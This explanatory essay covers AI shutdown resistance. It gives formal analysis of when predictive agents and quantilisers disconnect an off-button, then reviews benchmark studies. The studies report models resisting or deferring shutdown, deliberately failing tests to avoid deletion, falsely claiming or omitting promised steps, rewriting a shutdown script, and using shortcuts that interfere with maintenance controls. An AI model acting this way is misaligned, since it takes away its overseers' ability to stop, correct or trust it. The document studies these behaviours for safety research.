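The post applies this to a shutdown game. One player plays an Atari video game, and a supervisor has a 1% chance of pressing a button that stops the player and sets the score to 0. The player can disconnect the button at no cost. A maximiser therefore disconnects it. Suppose that only 0.1% of the recorded players disconnected it, and that everyone who wasn't shut down succeeded. Then

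P(disconnect | success) = 0.001 × 1 / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00101

Conditioning on success raises the probability of disconnecting the button from 0.1% to about 0.101%. In the running example, where a press has probability 0.2 and success means finishing the task, it rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. The agent can still learn to play well, because good moves are common in the records of successful players. But the low probability of disconnecting the button depends entirely on those records. If half the recorded players had disconnected it, the agent would do so slightly more than half the time.

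### Asking for a score nobody has reached

P(success | a) can't be more than 1, so conditioning on success multiplies an action's prior by at most 1/P(success). In the shutdown game nearly everyone succeeds, so this maximum is close to 1. One commenter on the post objected that people will ask for outcomes never seen before, and that an agent may be unable to reach some of them with its shutdown button connected.

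Suppose the supervisor has a 1% chance of pressing the button at every step, and someone asks for a score that takes 1,000 steps to reach. A player with a connected button lasts that long with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the button's effect is visible enough in the records for the model to extrapolate correctly, the same 0.1% prior now gives

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000043) ≈ 0.96

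The agent disconnects the button 96% of the time. The post's author replied that it is partly an empirical question how models extrapolate to unseen scores, and that an action with a low prior might stay unlikely even if the model "understands" that the action helps.

The author also suggested lowering the temperature setting, which makes a model favour its likelier predictions. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them, which reduces the 0.101% to about one in a million. In the 1,000-step game, it would raise the 96% to 99.8%.

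### Retraining on winners

Another commenter asked where the records come from. If a reward-maximising agent produced them, they already contain its tampering. If they record random play, one round of training won't produce a good player, and developers will want to let the model play, keep the successful games and train it again on those. Players who disconnect the button succeed slightly more often, so each round's training data will contain slightly more games in which the button is disconnected.

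In the shutdown game, each round multiplies the odds of disconnecting by 1/0.99. Starting from odds of 1 to 999, the agent takes about 687 rounds to reach a one-half probability of disconnecting. With a press probability of 0.2, as in the running example, it takes about 31. The probability of an action that doubles the chance of success would rise from 0.1% to one half in 10 rounds. So if presses were rare and the developers knew when to stop, they could stop after the agent learned to play well and before it learned to disconnect its button.

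Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that this process converges to an optimal policy if every action starts with a probability above 0 and success is all or nothing. In the shutdown game, the optimal policy disconnects the button.

They also explain why an agent that hasn't been through this process tends to be overcautious. In their example, a player chooses three cards, each a heart or a diamond. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses, so the best opening is a diamond. But among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who open with a diamond win. A model trained on their games and asked to win therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time. It chooses as if a worse player were going to make its later moves. After successive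 rounds of retraining on its own wins, it opens with a diamond half the time, then two-thirds, then four-fifths.

A predictive agent would likewise avoid a multi-step plan for disabling a shutdown button if the recorded agents usually failed at the later steps. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately preserve such misjudgements to limit what an agent can do. This makes the agent perform worse. In Douglas and colleagues' experiment with noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83.

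### Sampling from the better part of a trusted distribution

Quantilisation builds the same restraint into the agent's rule for choosing actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. The designer starts with a distribution of actions, for example weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top share q, and picks one of those at random according to the original weights. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution.

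Suppose disabling the button has a probability of 0.1% in the trusted distribution and scores higher than anything else.

| Share of actions kept | Probability of disabling the button |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1% |
| Top 1% | 10% |
| Top 0.1% | 100% |

Taylor proves the corresponding limit on harm. Sampling from the top 10% of actions causes at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as sampling from the trusted distribution, and sampling from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. The same limit applies to a predictive agent with P(success) in place of q, so asking it for a score that has a one-in-a-thousand chance carries about the same risk as keeping only the top thousandth of actions.

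Developers of language models already use a similar method called best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) studies a version with a penalty for departing from the original model. The best policy under that penalty is the original model conditioned on a reward above some threshold, which has the same form as a quantiliser. Plain best-of-N keeps answers less close to the original model's usual output. With 100 samples, an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears 9.5% of the time, and best-of-N selects it whenever it appears if the reward model scores it highest.

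The limit applies to each decision separately, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. An agent with a 1% chance of disabling its button at each of 100 independent decisions has a 63% chance of doing it at least once. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that the designer must find a trustworthy distribution and choose q without knowing how large the errors are. Lowering q seems to keep improving the agent's performance until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. A quantiliser also has no special reason to keep its rule when it changes itself or builds new agents. A related worry is that it might hand its decisions to a maximiser. MIRI answers that it won't if the trusted distribution makes doing so very unlikely, but that condition may not hold for a distribution based on engineers, who build optimising software all the time.

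### Language models combine several ways of choosing

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then train it with rewards, often on its own outputs, the kind of retraining that Douglas and colleagues analyse. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act, including the results they expect from each action. An agent built on such a model can therefore resist shutdown because it forecasts that shutdown would stop its task, because training rewarded it for finishing, or because the text it learned from makes resistance a likely continuation.

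The last of these needs no planning. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single question-and-answer pairs that presented continued operation as worth preserving. In one answer to the question "Are you alive?", the model explains that shutdown would lose context and unfinished work. After training, the models argued for their own continuation in conversations about shutdown, replacement and migration that lasted up to eight turns.

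Predicting actions can also work against shutdown. In records of people doing their jobs, stopping halfway through a task may be rare, so a model that predicts what a capable worker would do next may predict more work. The Atari game doesn't show this problem because the rare action in it is disconnecting the button.

### Instructions and the maths test

In the best-known test, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down, and they counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok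 4 resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined a similar set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), mostly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem. They calculated each rate from 1,000 runs.

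| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply with shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. When Gemini failed to comply after a warning, it mentioned in its reasoning a need to finish its task or at least save its progress. The Google DeepMind researchers conclude that the models were unsure which of two instructions to follow and that the test offers little evidence of a survival drive, though they don't rule out a mild preference for survival. They also found that their own prompts worked better than Schlatter and colleagues' clarified prompts in the same environment.

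These results are evidence against a wish to survive, but they are also what we would expect from a planner that cares only about its task. Once the task is finished, V equals W in the general condition p(V − W) > c, so the planner has no reason to resist. Being replaced makes no further difference, since the unfinished task is lost either way. If the planner gives weight to its instructions, a clear order of priority changes its utility function.

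A commenter made much the same objection, arguing that a model may well recognise that avoiding shutdown would help with its task but, for now, give priority to explicit instructions. The reply distinguished narrow reasoning, in which shutdown would interrupt this particular task, from a general tendency towards self-preservation that a model might acquire in training. It said that narrow reasoning and obedience were enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that narrow reasoning was itself the worry, because a capable model can repeat it for almost any task. On the theory in the earlier sections, the commenter is right, because the argument for resistance requires only an unfinished task.

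### Shutdown requests dropped into recorded work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) turns existing records of agents at work into shutdown tests. Each test cuts a record off at some point, inserts a request to stop, and has a model continue from there. The model can stop, defer, refuse, or first check a cryptographic signature that shows whether the request comes from its operator. This check matters because an agent should ignore a stranger's request to stop.

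The researchers tested seven models with six different requests at ten points in each of 150 records, or 63,000 tests in all. The records came from bug fixing (the benchmark SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and real developers' sessions with coding assistants (SWE-chat). The table gives the percentage of tests in which the model didn't stop. The researchers ran a smaller set of the first two without the signature check.

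| Model | Bug fixing: check / no check | Command line: check / no check | Developer sessions: check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 / 8.7 | 11.7 / 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 / 16.0 | 8.5 / 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 / 11.0 | 3.9 / 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 / 6.7 | 1.1 / 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 3.7 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 / 3.7 | 0 / 23.0 | 0 |

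Low rates without the check aren't always a good sign. When the researchers planted an unauthorised stop request in files the agents read while working, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15. Fable 5, which had ignored many genuine requests without a signature, stopped in one case, and Qwen in none.

A separate model sorted the reasons that agents gave for not stopping. On command-line tasks, agents called the request suspicious in 38.6% of these responses and put the task first in 22.0%. In the developer sessions, putting the task first was the most common reason, at 25.8%. On bug fixing, agents gave no reason in 52.1% of these responses and said the work was nearly done in 14.4%. The rate of not stopping on bug fixing also rose from 0.3% near the start of a record to 1.2% near the end. A planner that discounts later rewards would behave like that because its reward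 gets closer, but so would an agent with a habit of finishing what it has started.

Some refusals are harder to attribute to confusion. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of refusals came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. But these made up less than 1% of all tests in those sessions, and some of the agents may have meant to stop, because in 18.5% of the refusals in those sessions the agent agreed to the request but selected "defer".

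Biyani and colleagues test only what an agent does after a request arrives, so the agent that tied its operator's shoelaces beforehand would get a perfect score.

### Decisions about the agent itself

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) covers more situations and newer models. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated person leaves an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand work to a replacement or report its own mistake. Across fifteen models, agents in 26.4% of runs acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome their user needed, and in 70% of those runs that outcome never happened.

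Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 64%, although it was among the most compliant in *ShutdownMod* when it could check a signature. Newer models weren't always better, since Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%. The rates cover nine types of decision, including shutdown, and count protests followed by compliance as well as refusals. They also count handing a delegated decision back to the user, which Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 43% of its cases and which a cautious user might welcome. Models resisted giving up access or computing power most often, in 69% of runs, while shutdown ranked near the middle.

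What the agents said often didn't match what they did. In 35% of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step its user wanted but never took it, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken a step it hadn't. Testers would miss these cases if they only asked a model what it would do or only read its replies.

Shutdown results for DeepSeek V4 Pro depend heavily on the test. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports an assessment by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that DeepSeek paid to examine the model. In that assessment, the model resisted shutdown in 40% of the relevant tests run without added guardrails. In *ShutdownMod*, it failed to stop in at most 16% of tests on any benchmark.

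凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports a case from actual work, in which a model serving as a research assistant inside OpenAI read in a chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. Instead, it saved handover notes, warned the researchers about the interruption and asked them for a missing access key, which it then used to move itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not regard this as misalignment but said that a model that prepares for its own shutdown could make other incidents worse. The model had evidently predicted its shutdown and planned around it without opposing the people in charge, though an operator who wanted to shut it down permanently might have objected to the move.

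### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in actual use, or it may treat avoiding shutdown as the puzzle it is supposed to solve. The Google DeepMind researchers found signs that Gemini did the latter. In 33% of the non-compliant runs with no instruction about shutdown, Gemini's output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The figure was 89% in non-compliant runs where Gemini had been told to comply.

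Models differ widely in how often they voice such suspicions. Zhang and colleagues had the written reasoning of three models. Kimi K3 called the situation a test in 95% of runs and Qwen 3.8 27B in 98%, but gpt-oss-120b, an older open model from OpenAI, did so in only 5%. Kimi still showed self-preservation in 29% of its runs and Qwen in 48%. Telling agents outright that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%.

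Biyani and colleagues instead measured how recognisable their tests were to two outside models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the benchmark records scored above 0.9 even before the shutdown request appeared. Developer sessions scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 with it, close to the 0.81 for a set of transcripts from real use. Tests built from real sessions are therefore hard to tell from ordinary work, at least for those two models. The models being tested may be better or worse at telling them apart, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

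### Forecast, ambiguity or habit

An agent can ignore a shutdown request because it predicts that resisting will lead to a better outcome, because its instructions are ambiguous, or because it has a habit of finishing tasks. Changing one condition at a time can help to tell these causes apart. Resistance based on predicted outcomes should fall when resisting achieves less, and resistance caused by an ambiguous instruction should end when the instruction is made clear. A habit should persist even when finishing the task no longer matters.

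Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, varied how useful it was to break a rule. Ten models worked on seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Some shortcuts interfered with a shutdown or maintenance control, and others took money or computing resources. The models used the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those 86 runs.

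| Change in conditions | Change in shortcut use (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Official procedure can't complete the task | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Rule against the shortcut made vague | +4.8 |
| Task described as critical | 0.0 |
| Existential framing added to a critical task | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 |

The last row is the best evidence here that consequences matter. When the shortcut stopped helping, its use fell from about 8% to under 1%, even though permission stayed the same. Vague rules also had an effect, though a smaller one than a blocked procedure. Dramatic wording about the stakes had no effect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues nevertheless found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. In 89% of the cases that a review of the records confirmed, the model had tried the official procedure first, so it mostly used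 the shortcut after getting stuck.

*SurvAIval* includes a change that corresponds closely to V − W. In the original scenarios, the work had about a 30% chance of getting done without the agent. When the researchers made the work certain to get done anyway, runs in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 16%, and those in which the agent cited its task fell from about 12% to 6%. An ideal planner that cared only about the task would have stopped resisting, so predicting whether the task will get done explains some of the behaviour but leaves much of it unexplained.

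Some of the remainder concerned the agent's own fate. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases in which it cited its own fate fell from 10% of runs to 3%, while those citing the task stayed at 12%. In matched scenarios, agents also deliberately failed a knowledge test more often when a high score would lead to their deletion (24% of runs) than when the score had no effect (5%). The maths test showed less of this behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences between models may explain such disagreements. The knowledge test result also doesn't establish a wish to survive, since a model could have learned from stories how a threatened AI is expected to behave.

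Other behaviour looks more like a habit of keeping things running. When asked to choose which services would survive a cost cut, agents improperly protected an ordinary software tool in 64% of runs and themselves in 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. Such a habit may also explain why, in *ShutdownMod* without the signature check, 77% of the non-compliant responses continued the task without deferring or refusing. An agent that was predicting the next step of a job could have done this, but so could one that had weighed the request and decided against it.

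None of these experiments varies how much a model plans. Biyani and colleagues requested medium reasoning effort for every model on both benchmarks, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed the incentives but not the planning. The closest evidence comes from the reasoning that Zhang and colleagues collected. When a model mentioned its own survival in its reasoning without dismissing it, 59% to 73% of runs showed self-preservation, depending on the model. When the model dismissed survival as a reason, 14% to 20% did. This is a correlation, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its choice.

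Armstrong's block-pushing robot blocks the camera only when it plans far enough ahead, which suggests a direct test for language models. Researchers could keep the task and the shutdown request fixed and change the reasoning budget or the number of steps the model has to look ahead. They would also need to vary the clarity of the instructions, because a model that thinks for longer may read them more carefully. If forecasting drives resistance, more planning should increase resistance where it would help the model achieve its goal and reduce it where it wouldn't. If the model instead resists out of a habit of finishing tasks, its resistance should depend much less on what resisting would achieve.
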